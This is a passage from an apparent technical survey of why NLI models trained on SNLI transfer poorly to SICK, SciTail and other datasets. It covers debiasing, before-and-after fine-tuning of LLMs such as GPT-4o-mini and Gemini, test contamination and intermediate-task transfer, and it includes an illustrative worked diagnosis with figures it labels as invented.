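All five methods improved the average on the targets, which is evidence that hypothesis cues hurt transfer. But the improvement is small. DRiFt narrowed the difference between SNLI and the targets by 11.6 points, from 30.2 to 18.6, but 8.3 of those points came from doing worse on SNLI. The gain on the targets was only 3.3 points, or 11% of the original fall. The random forest that uses only the similarity between the two sentences still did slightly better on the targets, with 53.2%.

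Hypothesis cues may lower accuracy by more than 3.3 points. DRiFt reduces the training signal from every pair that the cue model classifies easily, including pairs that could have taught the main model something about meaning, so losing this signal offsets part of the benefit of removing the cues. It also does not correct for word overlap when the cue model is given only the hypothesis. However, Zhang and colleagues used labelled pairs from the targets to choose the settings, which probably makes the methods look slightly better than they are.

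### How much of the fall remains

For transfer from SNLI to SICK, these experiments give a rough idea of each cause's share of the 30-point gap. Subject matter should contribute almost nothing. The relabelled pairs account for at most 11 points, and hypothesis cues for perhaps three, if the average over 14 datasets holds for SICK. Even if we simply add these up, more than half of the gap is left. (The figures come from different models, so the sum is only a guide.)

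The most likely explanation for the rest of the fall seems to be SNLI's rule that both sentences describe one photo, which could lower accuracy by up to 22 points on unrelated sentences. If so, much of the fall is little evidence of whether the model can infer. The main alternative is that the model relies on word overlap and other relations between the sentences that DRiFt didn't target here. A confusion matrix would help decide between these explanations, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis left a thorough error analysis for later.

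### A worked diagnosis

The numbers below are invented to illustrate such an analysis. An SNLI-trained encoder gets 2,790 of SICK's 4,906 test pairs right (56.9%), and the same encoder trained on SICK gets 4,268 right (87.0%).

| Correct label | SNLI-trained: entailment | SNLI-trained: neutral | SNLI-trained: contradiction | SICK-trained: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1,090 | 214 | 100 | 1,210 |
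| Neutral | 380 | 1,190 | 1,220 | 2,440 |
| Contradiction | 30 | 172 | 510 | 618 |

1. **Find the label where the gap is.** The SICK-trained encoder gets 1,478 more pairs right, and 1,250 of them are neutral. The SNLI-trained encoder recognises entailments and contradictions reasonably well.

2. **Merge neutral and contradiction.** The SNLI-trained encoder now gets 4,182 pairs right, or 85.2%. Suppose the SICK-trained one wrongly answers "entailment" for 190 pairs, which gives it 4,522, or 92.2%. The gap shrinks from 30.1 points to 6.9, so about 23 points depend on the line between neutral and contradiction.

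3. **Look up the new labels.** Of the 1,220 neutral pairs that the encoder called contradictions, say 310 are contradictions in the relabelled SICK. The encoder was arguably right about these, and they are worth 6.3 points.

4. **Check relatedness.** Say 600 of the other 910 pairs have a relatedness score below 3. SNLI's one-photo rule would explain these answers, but so would a habit of answering "contradiction" whenever two sentences share few words. Entailed pairs with low overlap can separate the two explanations. If the encoder calls most of those contradictions as well, it is going by overlap.

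5. **Test for cues in the hypothesis.** Give the 910 hypotheses to a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI. If it answers "contradiction" much more often for them than for SICK's other neutral pairs, cues in the hypothesis are a plausible cause. The researcher can then replace the suspicious words and see whether the full encoder changes its answer.

6. **Test for overlap in the other direction.** The encoder called 380 neutral pairs entailments. Use SICK's record of rewriting rules to pick out the pairs with rearranged words. If the encoder answers "entailment" for nearly all of them, it has the weakness that HANS was designed to expose.

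With these numbers, the researcher could attribute 6.3 points to disputed labels with some confidence. The 600 unrelated pairs, which account for another 12.2 points, would stay undecided until step 4 was complete. Repeating the analysis with several random seeds would also be sensible, especially for small groups such as the rearranged sentences.

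## Large language models before and after fine-tuning

BERT can't label sentence pairs until someone fine-tunes it, so a low transfer score doesn't show whether it ever had the ability that the target dataset tests. A large language model (LLM) such as GPT-4o-mini can do the task from a prompt, which lets researchers test it on the target dataset, fine-tune it on the source dataset and test it on the target again. Difficult subject matter or wrong labels can't by themselves explain a lower score on the second test, because the target's sentences and labels are the same both times, so the model or the way it answers must have changed.

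### Ten thousand SNLI pairs

Stacey and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also fine-tuned a third model, Cohere's Command R, but report no scores for it from before fine-tuning. Customers can upload training data for these models but can't see the weights or alter the training method. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 10,000 SNLI pairs, which cost about five dollars for GPT-4o-mini, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

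They then tested the models on 11 other test sets. These include SciTail, both parts of MultiNLI and several less familiar ones:

- ANLI has three rounds of pairs that people wrote to fool the models of the time.
- WANLI's makers used difficult training pairs as their starting point.
- COPA-NLI asks which of two explanations is likelier. If an item was packed in bubble wrap, for example, "It was fragile" is a likelier cause than "It was small".
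- INLI includes a set of conclusions that the premise implies without stating.
- FEVER-NLI comes from a fact-checking dataset.

Stacey and colleagues called a test set "challenging" if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning, in percent:

| Test set | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after | Gemini before | Gemini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
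| SNLI | 85.0 | 92.5 | 82.4 | 92.6 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 79.7 | 72.7 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 63.9 | 58.1 | 71.5 | 64.1 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 58.3 | 55.4 | 67.1 | 61.5 |
| COPA-NLI | 63.6 | 56.2 | 92.3 | 75.8 |
| INLI, implied conclusions | 60.8 | 61.4 | 85.1 | 58.8 |
| WANLI | 64.9 | 60.6 | 65.4 | 62.6 |
| **Average of the six harder sets** | 64.8 | 59.6 | 76.9 | 65.9 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 84.6 | 86.9 | 83.2 | 88.3 |
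| MultiNLI, mismatched | 85.1 | 87.2 | 82.5 | 88.5 |
| FEVER-NLI | 73.5 | 71.2 | 72.9 | 71.6 |
| SciTail | 84.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 73.4 |
| INLI, other pairs | 87.3 | 80.2 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| **Average of the five easier sets** | 83.0 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 81.4 |

Both models improved on MultiNLI, which was collected in the same way as SNLI. GPT-4o-mini's largest fall was 12.1 points, on SciTail. That fall accounts for 2.4 points of the model's 3.4-point average loss on the easier sets. Gemini gained slightly on SciTail, but it had started 12 points below GPT-4o-mini.

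Gemini's accuracy fell most on implied conclusions, by 26.3 points. In one of these pairs, which INLI labels as entailment, neighbours whisper about a woman who drops litter on her overgrown lawn, and the hypothesis is that they dislike how she neglects her property. SNLI's workers had to write something "definitely true" for that label, so fine-tuning on SNLI may have taught Gemini to treat mere implications as neutral. If so, Gemini would have learned a different labelling convention rather than lost an ability. The COPA-NLI results are harder to explain this way, because Gemini could clearly compare two explanations before fine-tuning but got a quarter of the pairs wrong afterwards.

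The grouping depends on the scores after fine-tuning, so it slightly exaggerates GPT-4o-mini's fall on the harder sets. The first round of ANLI counts as harder only because the model's score on it fell from 77.0% to 66.0%. Without that round, the average fall on the harder sets is 4.0 points instead of 5.1.

### What else changed

The two tests differed in more than the models' weights. Before fine-tuning, the prompt contained three solved examples with written reasoning, so the models presumably wrote out their reasoning too. Stacey and colleagues did not train the fine-tuned models to do this. Some of the fall could therefore come from answering without reasoning first, rather than from anything specific to SNLI. Prompting the original model for a label alone would help test this.

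Some of their other results help to separate the two explanations. They also trained GPT-4o-mini on different amounts of SNLI data and on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs:

| Fine-tuning data | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | SciTail | Six harder sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted, with reasoning) | 85.0% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 64.8% |
| 5,000 SNLI pairs | 92.2% | 86.9% | 76.5% | 59.7% |
| 10,000 SNLI pairs | 92.5% | 86.9% | 72.6% | 59.6% |
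| 20,000 SNLI pairs | 92.8% | 87.3% | 69.7% | 59.6% |
| 10,000 MultiNLI pairs | 91.4% | 90.7% | 85.6% | 56.8% |

The loss on SciTail must come mainly from training on SNLI. After training on MultiNLI, the model scored 85.6% on SciTail, slightly above the prompted model's score with reasoning. Increasing the SNLI training data from 5,000 to 20,000 pairs raised accuracy on SNLI by 0.6 points but lowered it on SciTail by 6.9. The SciTail scores of the 10,000-pair models had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across seeds, so a 6.9-point difference between two five-run averages is unlikely to be chance.

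On the harder sets, by contrast, the whole fall occurs within the first 5,000 training pairs, and it is larger after training on MultiNLI. We would expect this if the model had mainly lost the benefit of written reasoning, but an early change in how it interprets the labels would produce the same pattern.

When GPT-4o-mini is trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, it scores 3.8 points below the same model trained on MultiNLI. In the other direction, this target gap is 1.1 points. BERT's gaps were 8.5 and 10.0 points, so most of the difficulty of moving between these two datasets has disappeared. On SciTail, however, the SNLI-trained GPT-4o-mini still scores about 24 points below a Llama 3 8B trained on SciTail, roughly the gap that researchers found for networks older than BERT.

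### Encoders and LLMs on SciTail

Stacey and colleagues also fine-tuned three encoder models on all of SNLI:

| Model | SNLI training pairs | SNLI | SciTail | Six harder sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | About 550,000 | 92.6% | 71.1% | 42.6% |
| DeBERTa-base | About 550,000 | 92.6% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| DeBERTa-large | About 550,000 | 93.1% | 74.9% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.5% | 72.6% | 59.6% |
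| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 | 92.6% | 73.4% | 65.9% |
| Command R | 10,000 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 59.5% |

They conclude that LLMs transfer much better than encoders and that researchers should stop using encoders as baselines. Results on the harder sets support this, since every LLM beat the best encoder by at least 11 points, but on SciTail DeBERTa-large did better than GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. After training on 20,000 SNLI pairs, GPT-4o-mini scored about the same on SciTail as the random forest that Zhang and colleagues trained on 19 measures of similarity.

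The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the encoders. They trained on 55 times as many SNLI pairs, which may have hurt their transfer, since extra SNLI data made GPT-4o-mini worse on SciTail. A useful test would be to train DeBERTa on 10,000 pairs and measure how well it transfers.

Command R's good result may have a similar explanation. Under the companies' default settings, Command R made one pass over the training data, GPT-4o-mini made two and Gemini made 13. Command R, which had the lightest training, ended with the lowest SNLI score and the highest SciTail score. But the models differ in many other ways, and without a score for Command R before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether it lost any accuracy.

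### Changing part of the training data

Debiasing methods usually require control over the training procedure, which customers of these companies don't have. Stacey and colleagues instead changed the training data. They replaced up to 500 pairs per label, for a total of up to 15% of the 10,000 pairs.

One approach was to find more difficult SNLI pairs. In uncertainty sampling, the fine-tuned model labels another 10,000 SNLI pairs, and the researchers pick those for which its three probabilities have the highest entropy:

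*H* = −(*e* log *e* + *n* log *n* + *c* log *c*)

Here *e*, *n* and *c* are the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction. Entropy is zero when one label has probability 1 and highest when all three are equally likely. Other versions used the pairs the model got wrong, or those it rated as difficult on a scale from 1 to 10. The team also joined three hypotheses for the same caption into one. The joined hypothesis is a contradiction if any part is a contradiction, otherwise neutral if any part is neutral, and an entailment only if every part is.

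The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini write new pairs before it was fine-tuned. The prompts asked for 51 kinds of sentences, including ones about railways, lines from legal contracts and descriptions of medical procedures. The model then labelled each pair eight times, and the team kept only the pairs that got the same label every time. In a related version, GPT-4o-mini labelled pairs that an older GPT-3 model had written in the style of MultiNLI's training genres.

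| Replacement pairs | SciTail | Five easier sets | Six harder sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 79.6% | 59.6% |
| Random SNLI pairs | 69.6% | 79.2% | 59.5% |
| SNLI pairs the model got wrong | 67.5% | 78.6% | 59.4% |
| Joined SNLI hypotheses | 69.9% | 78.9% | 60.8% |
| SNLI pairs the model rated difficult | 71.9% | 79.9% | 60.5% |
| SNLI pairs with the highest entropy | 71.5% | 80.3% | 61.1% |
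| Generated, MultiNLI's genres | 81.0% | 83.2% | 58.9% |
| Generated, one-sentence premises | 81.7% | 83.3% | 58.8% |
| Generated, four-sentence premises | 79.0% | 82.5% | 58.4% |
| Generated, four-sentence premises and complex hypotheses | 76.7% | 82.2% | 60.9% |

The difficult SNLI pairs improved results only on the harder sets, and only slightly. Stacey and colleagues found that uncertainty sampling gained 1.5 points with five seeds and 0.9 when they repeated the comparison with 20. Many of the pairs were difficult because their labels were wrong. They inspected 50 pairs per method and disagreed with the label of 54% of those the model had got wrong and 24% of those with the highest entropy, compared with 4% of ordinary SNLI pairs.

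The generated pairs had a much larger effect on SciTail. Pairs with one-sentence premises restored 9.1 of the 12.1 points GPT-4o-mini had lost. The same method raised Gemini from 73.4% to 84.4%, and pairs generated by GPT-4o-mini raised Command R from 85.8% to 88.5%.

Variety in the training data seems to matter more for this gain than a match in subject. A few of the 51 prompts concerned science, for example the properties of a chemical element, but the pairs in MultiNLI's genres helped almost as much, and MultiNLI has no school science. Generating text in those genres didn't particularly help on MultiNLI itself. When the rest of the training data came from MultiNLI, which is already varied, generated pairs made almost no difference on SciTail (85.8% against 85.6%).

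The gain may also come from the labels on the generated pairs. These are GPT-4o-mini's own answers from before its fine-tuning, so training on them may partly preserve how the model used to judge entailment. Training on the same pairs with human labels would show how much of the gain comes from the sentences and how much from the labels.

### LLMs on SICK

Stacey and colleagues did not test their models on SICK, so there is no before-and-after comparison for the dataset on which encoders transfer worst. There are scores for prompted models, however. Negru, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *MorphNLI*, compared GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with two fine-tuned models, RoBERTa and BART:

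| Model | Fine-tuning data | SICK | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 60.4% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 62.3% | 79.7% |
| RoBERTa | MultiNLI | 56.6% | 89.9% |
| BART | SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER | 59.3% | 88.2% |
| RoBERTa | SICK | 90.6% | 53.0% |
| BART | SICK | 89.9% | 46.9% |

On SICK, GPT-4o scored only about three points higher than always answering "neutral" would, and lower than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The small MiniLM encoder that Feng and Bikakis trained on SICK beat GPT-4o by 27 points. Their October 2026 paper reports no LLM score for SICK, although they used the much newer GPT-6 to label short phrases from the sentences.

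GPT-4o got almost as many SICK pairs wrong as the encoders, which scored about 57%, even though the researchers hadn't fine-tuned it on SNLI. So a low SICK score isn't good evidence that training on one dataset has narrowed a model's abilities.

Negru and colleagues tested a method called text morphing, in which a language model turns the premise into the hypothesis through small edits that each replace, remove or insert a phrase. An NLI model labels every step, and the first label that isn't "entailment" becomes the answer. If GPT-4o had trouble with SICK because the inferences were too complex, we would expect smaller steps to help. But they raised its accuracy by only 0.7 points on SICK, and lowered it by ten on MultiNLI.

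The researchers also read GPT-4o's explanations for 20 SICK pairs. In six of them, it wrongly assumed that both sentences described the same situation. In one pair, a dog has its head inside a red and green gift bag, and the hypothesis is that "the red and brown dog" isn't digging its nose inside a holiday gift bag. GPT-4o took them for the same dog and answered "contradiction". (Six in 20 isn't an estimate for the whole dataset, because the team did not choose the pairs purely at random. They took five that RoBERTa got right only with morphing, five that it got right only without, five that it got right both ways and five that it got wrong both ways.)

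Negru and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o learned this habit from SNLI, which has been on the web since 2015 and may have been in its training data. GPT-4o could also have made the assumption without seeing SNLI, since people often read two adjacent sentences as being about the same thing. SICK's annotators sometimes did so too. Feng and Bikakis print an example that pairs a man who "is not exercising" with a man doing pull-ups, which SICK labels a contradiction. No single rule about shared events would give the expected answer for both the dog and the man.

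Scoring GPT-4o's answers against the relabelled SICK would show how much of the shortfall comes from disputed labels. It would also be useful to state in the prompt that the two sentences may describe different events. If accuracy then rose sharply, that would mean GPT-4o could already draw the inferences and had lacked only the labelling convention.

### Evidence that fine-tuned models generalise well

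According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, LLMs do well on NLI pairs like those they trained on, but their performance drops quickly on others, which suggests that they recognise patterns more than they reason. The results for GPT-4o-mini support only part of this. Fine-tuning on SNLI made it worse on SciTail, but it had scored 84.6% there without fine-tuning and stayed at that level after training on MultiNLI.

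Other studies have found that fine-tuning generalises as well as prompting or better. Stacey and colleagues cite Mosbach and colleagues (2023), who gave models 16 examples, either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. The larger models did better on unfamiliar data after fine-tuning than with prompting. Ghosh and colleagues got the same result on MultiNLI. They argue that earlier comparisons disagree partly because researchers gave the two methods unequal numbers of examples, compared models of different sizes or stopped fine-tuning too early.

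By this standard, Stacey and colleagues' comparison is also unequal, because it uses three examples in the prompt and 10,000 for fine-tuning. But they wanted to know what a capable model loses when someone fine-tunes it in the usual way, whereas Ghosh and colleagues wanted to know which method learns more from the same examples.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on how well the model could do the task beforehand. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Without examples in the prompt, even the largest, with 405 billion parameters, did poorly on SNLI and MultiNLI. One example helped a lot, and the improvement levelled off at around ten. A model that can barely do the task from a prompt has less to lose from fine-tuning than GPT-4o-mini had.

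Experiments with very little training data suggest that the first examples mostly teach the task. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned two openly available models on small samples of SNLI, averaging over three runs:

| SNLI training pairs | OPT 30B on SNLI | OPT 30B on SciTail | OLMo2 32B on SNLI | OLMo2 32B on SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 75.8% | 60.9% | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| 64 | 94.5% | 76.3% | 92.7% | 61.0% |
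| 128 | 96.1% | 76.8% | 98.0% | 60.7% |

OPT gained almost 16 points on SciTail between 32 and 128 training pairs, whereas GPT-4o-mini lost points between 5,000 and 20,000 pairs. The two results are compatible if a model first learns what the task is and only later the peculiarities of SNLI. But OLMo2 learned SNLI even better than OPT and gained nothing on SciTail.

How Boglioni and colleagues handled the labels may explain OLMo2's result. They removed neutral pairs and trained the models to answer "Yes" for entailment and "No" otherwise, so every "No" in the SNLI training data was a contradiction. SciTail has no contradictions, and its neutral pairs presumably counted as "No". A model that had learned to answer "No" only when two sentences conflict would answer "Yes" to most SciTail pairs with irrelevant premises.

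### Whether one target predicts another

The OPT and OLMo2 results also show why one target dataset isn't enough to compare models. After training on 128 SNLI pairs, OPT 30B scored 16 points higher than OLMo2 32B on SciTail, but 12 points lower on ANLI and 20 points lower on PAWS. On MultiNLI, they were within two points of each other.

To see whether good results on different targets at least tend to go together, Boglioni and colleagues saved each model at several points in a training run and tested every saved version on all the datasets. Scores on two targets might rise together simply because the model is getting better at the source, so they first removed that effect. For a version saved at time *t*, they calculated

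residual on target *d* = actual accuracy on *d* − accuracy on *d* predicted from source accuracy

and then correlated the residuals for each pair of targets. Suppose versions with 90% accuracy on SNLI usually score 70% on SciTail and 60% on ANLI. A version that scores 75% and 57% has residuals of +5 and −3. If most versions look like this, with one residual positive and the other negative, the correlation is negative.

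The correlations had no consistent sign and did not tend to be stronger in larger models. Each describes one model at different points in its training, so they do not show how models differ from one another. Stacey and colleagues' scores give some idea of that. DeBERTa-base was the worst of their six fine-tuned models on the harder sets and on matched MultiNLI, but second best on SciTail. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini scored 12 points higher than Gemini on SciTail and 12 points lower on the harder sets.

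### Test data seen in pretraining

SNLI, SICK and SciTail were on the web years before companies trained these LLMs. If GPT-4o-mini's training data included SciTail's test pairs with their labels, its score of 84.6% may partly reflect memorization. Fine-tuning on SNLI could then have lowered the score by disrupting what the model had memorized, without affecting its ability to infer.

Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have seen some of the test sets. Gemini scored only 72.6% on SciTail before fine-tuning, and GPT-4o scored only 60.4% on SICK, which is weak evidence against extensive memorisation. Boglioni and colleagues used two published detection methods to check whether OPT and OLMo2 had seen the test data. The results were mostly inconclusive but suggested that the models had not memorised the test sets outright.

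Madaan and colleagues had better evidence, because they trained two models from scratch and could search the training text. They marked a test pair as seen according to how much of it consisted of eight-token sequences that also occurred in that text. They then calculated

estimated gain = accuracy on all pairs − accuracy on pairs not marked as seen

Large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI counted as seen in training when the threshold was low, but the gain was close to zero. The likely reason is that the overlap is in the premises, which come from public sources. A model can be trained on a caption without seeing the hypothesis a worker wrote for it or the label.

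Only the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, provides a real test, because the smaller one never rose above chance on SNLI or MultiNLI and so had no above-chance score that could have been inflated. The result also applies only to Meta's training text. Outsiders cannot search OpenAI's or Google's, and Negru and colleagues cite evidence that GPT models have seen MultiNLI's development set.

If a model saw SNLI in pretraining and learned its cues and conventions, its score before fine-tuning already includes some of the effect of training on SNLI. Comparing its scores before and after fine-tuning therefore underestimates that effect.

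### Whether the datasets still separate strong models

SNLI scores no longer distinguish fine-tuned models from one another. Stacey and colleagues trained six models on SNLI, from DeBERTa-base to Gemini, and all scored between 91.1% and 93.1% on it. The same models differed by up to 15 points on SciTail and up to 24 points on the harder sets, so the differences between them appear mainly on datasets they weren't trained on.

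SNLI is still informative for prompted models without instruction training. Madaan and colleagues found clear differences on it between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and of Mistral. They did not test SICK or SciTail.

These are some of the newest scores for the three datasets, all from models that companies released in 2025 or earlier:

| | SNLI | SICK | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 85.0% (GPT-4o-mini) | 62.3% (GPT-4o-mini) | 84.6% (GPT-4o-mini) |
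| Fine-tuned on another dataset | 91.4% (GPT-4o-mini, on MultiNLI) | 59.3% (BART, on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER) | 85.8% (Command R, on SNLI) |
| Fine-tuned on the same dataset | 93.1% (DeBERTa-large) | 90.6% (RoBERTa) | 96.5% (Llama 3 8B) |

Today's models would probably do better on SciTail when prompted, since a score of 84.6% leaves plenty of room for improvement. It is less clear that they would do better on SICK, because even a model that reasons better would still have to guess which convention the annotators followed.

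The remaining errors on SNLI may not be worth removing. Stacey and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on published easy, ambiguous and hard parts of the test set. After fine-tuning, the model labelled 97.5% of the easy pairs and 68.0% of the hard pairs correctly. None of their changes to the training data shifted accuracy on the hard pairs by more than half a percentage point.

Madaan and colleagues used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each of about 1,500 SNLI pairs. The most popular label differed from SNLI's own label for a quarter of the pairs. Across all the pairs, the largest Llama model agreed with SNLI's labels 64.6% of the time and with the popular labels 67.3% of the time. It did best on the pairs where people agreed with each other. The researchers also examined 40 of its errors on MultiNLI and found some room for interpretation in every one.

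## Adding a little training on the target dataset

Direct transfer gives a model no chance to find out how the target's annotators used the labels. A second kind of test does. Researchers fine-tune a model on the source dataset, continue training it on some pairs from the target, and compare it with a model that trained on the same target pairs alone. For *n* target pairs,

transfer gain = *A*(source, then *n* target pairs) − *A*(*n* target pairs only)

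where both accuracies are on held-out pairs from the target. A positive gain means that the earlier training was useful, even if the model did badly on the target before it saw any of those pairs.

### From SNLI to SICK

Bowman and colleagues ran this test in the paper that introduced SNLI. They trained an LSTM on SNLI, copied its weights into a new network and trained that network on SICK only. The output layer, which produces the label probabilities, started from random weights instead. They also copied the record that the training algorithm uses to set its step sizes, so that the first updates would not destroy what the network had learned.

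| Training data | Accuracy on SICK's training pairs | Accuracy on SICK's test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 42.0% | 46.7% |
| SICK only | 100.0% | 71.3% |
| SNLI, then SICK | 99.9% | 80.8% |

The transfer gain is 9.5 points. Both networks trained on SICK fitted its training pairs almost perfectly, so SNLI helped by making the network generalise better from them. Before training on any SICK pairs, the SNLI-trained network labelled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral, as we would expect from SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same photo.

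The gain looks large partly because the LSTM trained on SICK alone was weak. A simple classifier in the same paper, based on individual words, word pairs and overlap, scored 77.8% after training only on SICK. The LSTM trained on both SNLI and SICK scored 3.0 points higher than that classifier but 3.8 points lower than the best SemEval system.

Bowman and colleagues found no settings that gave the method a competitive score on data from the third RTE challenge. They concluded that the 800 training pairs were too few for the model to adapt to an unfamiliar kind of text.

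### Retraining only the last layer

If an SNLI-trained model has the right information and merely attaches the wrong labels to it, retraining the output layer should be enough. Mou, Meng and colleagues (2016), in *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?*, tried this with a small convolutional network. They copied different parts of the network from SNLI and then either froze those parts or kept training them on SICK:

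| Copied from SNLI | Trained on SICK | SICK accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | 70.9% |
| Everything | Nothing | 43.1% |
| Everything but the output layer | Output layer only | 70.0% |
| Word vectors only | Everything | 71.0% |
| Everything but the output layer | Everything | 76.3% |
| Everything | Everything | 77.6% |

Retraining only the output layer, which has about 300 weights (100 inputs for each of three labels), raised accuracy by 27 points. The frozen layers must already have contained enough information for the network to do as well as one trained on SICK from scratch.

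However, that is a low bar, because a version of Bowman and colleagues' classifier that used only overlap and sentence length scored 69.6% after training on SICK. The frozen layers may therefore have captured little more than how similar the two sentences are.

More training on SNLI did not help. When Mou and colleagues copied the network after its second pass over SNLI, it reached 79.0% on SICK. With further passes, its SNLI accuracy rose from 72.7% to 76.3%, but the SICK score slowly fell by about 2.7 points, which they could not explain. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on SciTail also fell as its SNLI training grew, so the pattern may not be limited to small networks.

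The same effect is larger with InferSent. In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) trained this encoder on SNLI and then froze it, so that each sentence had a fixed vector. They then trained a logistic regression on SICK. For a pair of sentences with vectors *u* and *v*, its inputs were the two vectors, their element-by-element product and their absolute difference |*u* − *v*|. It scored 86.3%. InferSent's direct-transfer score on SICK is about 54%, so training a new classifier on the same kind of vectors adds about 32 points.

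It would be tempting to conclude that InferSent had learned from SNLI nearly everything it needed for SICK. But Conneau and colleagues also tested encoders that had never seen SNLI:

| Source of the sentence vectors | SICK accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encoder trained on SNLI | 86.3% |
| Encoder trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | 86.3% |
| Encoder with random weights | 83.4% |
| Encoder trained on the sentiment of film reviews | 83.1% |
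| Word vectors with no encoder | 78.6% |

An encoder with random weights and ordinary pretrained word vectors scores within 2.9 points of the encoder trained on SNLI, so most of the 32 points must come from the word vectors and SICK's own training pairs.

Conneau and colleagues suggest two reasons why InferSent beat the 2015 score of 80.8% on SICK. Its vectors may already contain what a model can learn from SNLI, and a small classifier has less to learn, which helps when the dataset is small. The random encoder also beats 80.8%, which favours the second reason. *An efficient framework for learning sentence representations* (2018) notes that InferSent's training on SNLI combines the two sentence vectors in the same way as the SICK test does, which probably gives it an advantage.

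### How few pairs BERT needs

In *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, Liu, He and colleagues (2019) measured how the gain changes with the number of target pairs. Their model, MT-DNN, is BERT with further training on the nine tasks of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. These tasks include MultiNLI, two smaller entailment datasets and three datasets on whether sentences have similar meanings, but not SNLI or SciTail. They then trained MT-DNN and plain BERT on random samples of SNLI or SciTail, and averaged development-set accuracy over five samples of each size.

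| Target | Share of training data | Pairs | BERT | MT-DNN | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.1% | 549 | 52.5% | 82.1% | 29.6 |
| SNLI | 1% | 5,493 | 78.1% | 85.2% | 7.1 |
| SNLI | 10% | 54,936 | 86.7% | 88.4% | 1.7 |
| SNLI | 100% | 549,367 | 91.0% | 91.5% | 0.5 |
| SciTail | 0.1% | 23 | 51.2% | 81.9% | 30.7 |
| SciTail | 1% | 235 | 82.2% | 88.3% | 6.1 |
| SciTail | 10% | 2,359 | 90.5% | 91.1% | 0.6 |
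| SciTail | 100% | 23,596 | 94.3% | 95.7% | 1.4 |

(The paper's text mentions 23 SNLI pairs, but that is the number for SciTail.)

On SciTail, MT-DNN did as well with 23 training pairs as BERT did with 235. On SNLI, BERT would need roughly 16,000 pairs to match MT-DNN's score with 549, assuming BERT's accuracy rises steadily between the sample sizes tested. *SMART* (2019) repeated the experiment with its more robust fine-tuning method and improved MT-DNN's scores by at most 0.8 points, so the result doesn't depend on one training method.

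Liu, He and colleagues don't report how MT-DNN does with no target pairs, so the curves lack a starting point. For SNLI we can estimate it from a BERT trained on MultiNLI, which scores 80.4% on SNLI without training on SNLI. The 549 pairs therefore probably added only a couple of points, and MT-DNN's 29.6-point gain over BERT mainly reflects how little BERT can learn from 549 pairs.

MT-DNN scored 81.9% on SciTail after training on 23 of its pairs. A BERT trained on 6,000 MultiNLI pairs scored 72.6% without training on SciTail, so the 23 pairs may have added several points, but they can't have taught MT-DNN much about science or inference. Simple cues aren't known to produce a score as high as 81.9% either. Models that saw only one sentence of each pair, or only the overlap between the two, got no higher than 73.4% even with all of SciTail's training pairs. MT-DNN must already have had most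 of the ability, and perhaps learned from the 23 pairs where SciTail's annotators drew the line between complete support and none.

### Which earlier training helps

MT-DNN's nine tasks leave open which of them helped. Researchers call a task that comes between pretraining and the target an intermediate task. Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, tested 33 of them one at a time with BERT. These are some of their results with 1,000 target pairs, averaged over 20 runs:

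| Intermediate task | What its labels record | Training examples | SNLI | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 46.7% | 64.1% |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | 393,000 | 79.5% | 85.5% |
| SNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | 570,000 | | 82.9% |
| SciTail | Entailment or neutral | 27,000 | 56.1% | |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 364,000 | 56.4% | 88.2% |
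| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 7,000 | 55.4% | 86.4% |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 3,700 | 51.9% | 84.7% |

Only MultiNLI helped much on SNLI, and it is the only one of these other tasks with a contradiction label. On SciTail, two similarity tasks worked better than either large entailment dataset. This is consistent with the random forest's good result on SciTail, and suggests that a model can adapt to SciTail quickly without having learned much about entailment.

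The gains are exaggerated because the BERT without an intermediate task often failed to train. Its SciTail scores had a standard deviation of 13.6 points between runs, compared with 1.4 when it was trained on QQP first. Its average score was still rising when Vu and colleagues stopped training after three passes over the data. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained a BERT on 1,000 SNLI pairs that scored 74.7%, 28 points more than Vu and colleagues' BERT without an intermediate task. Measured against that score, MultiNLI's gain on SNLI is 4.8 points instead of 32.8, although better settings would probably have helped the MultiNLI-trained model too.

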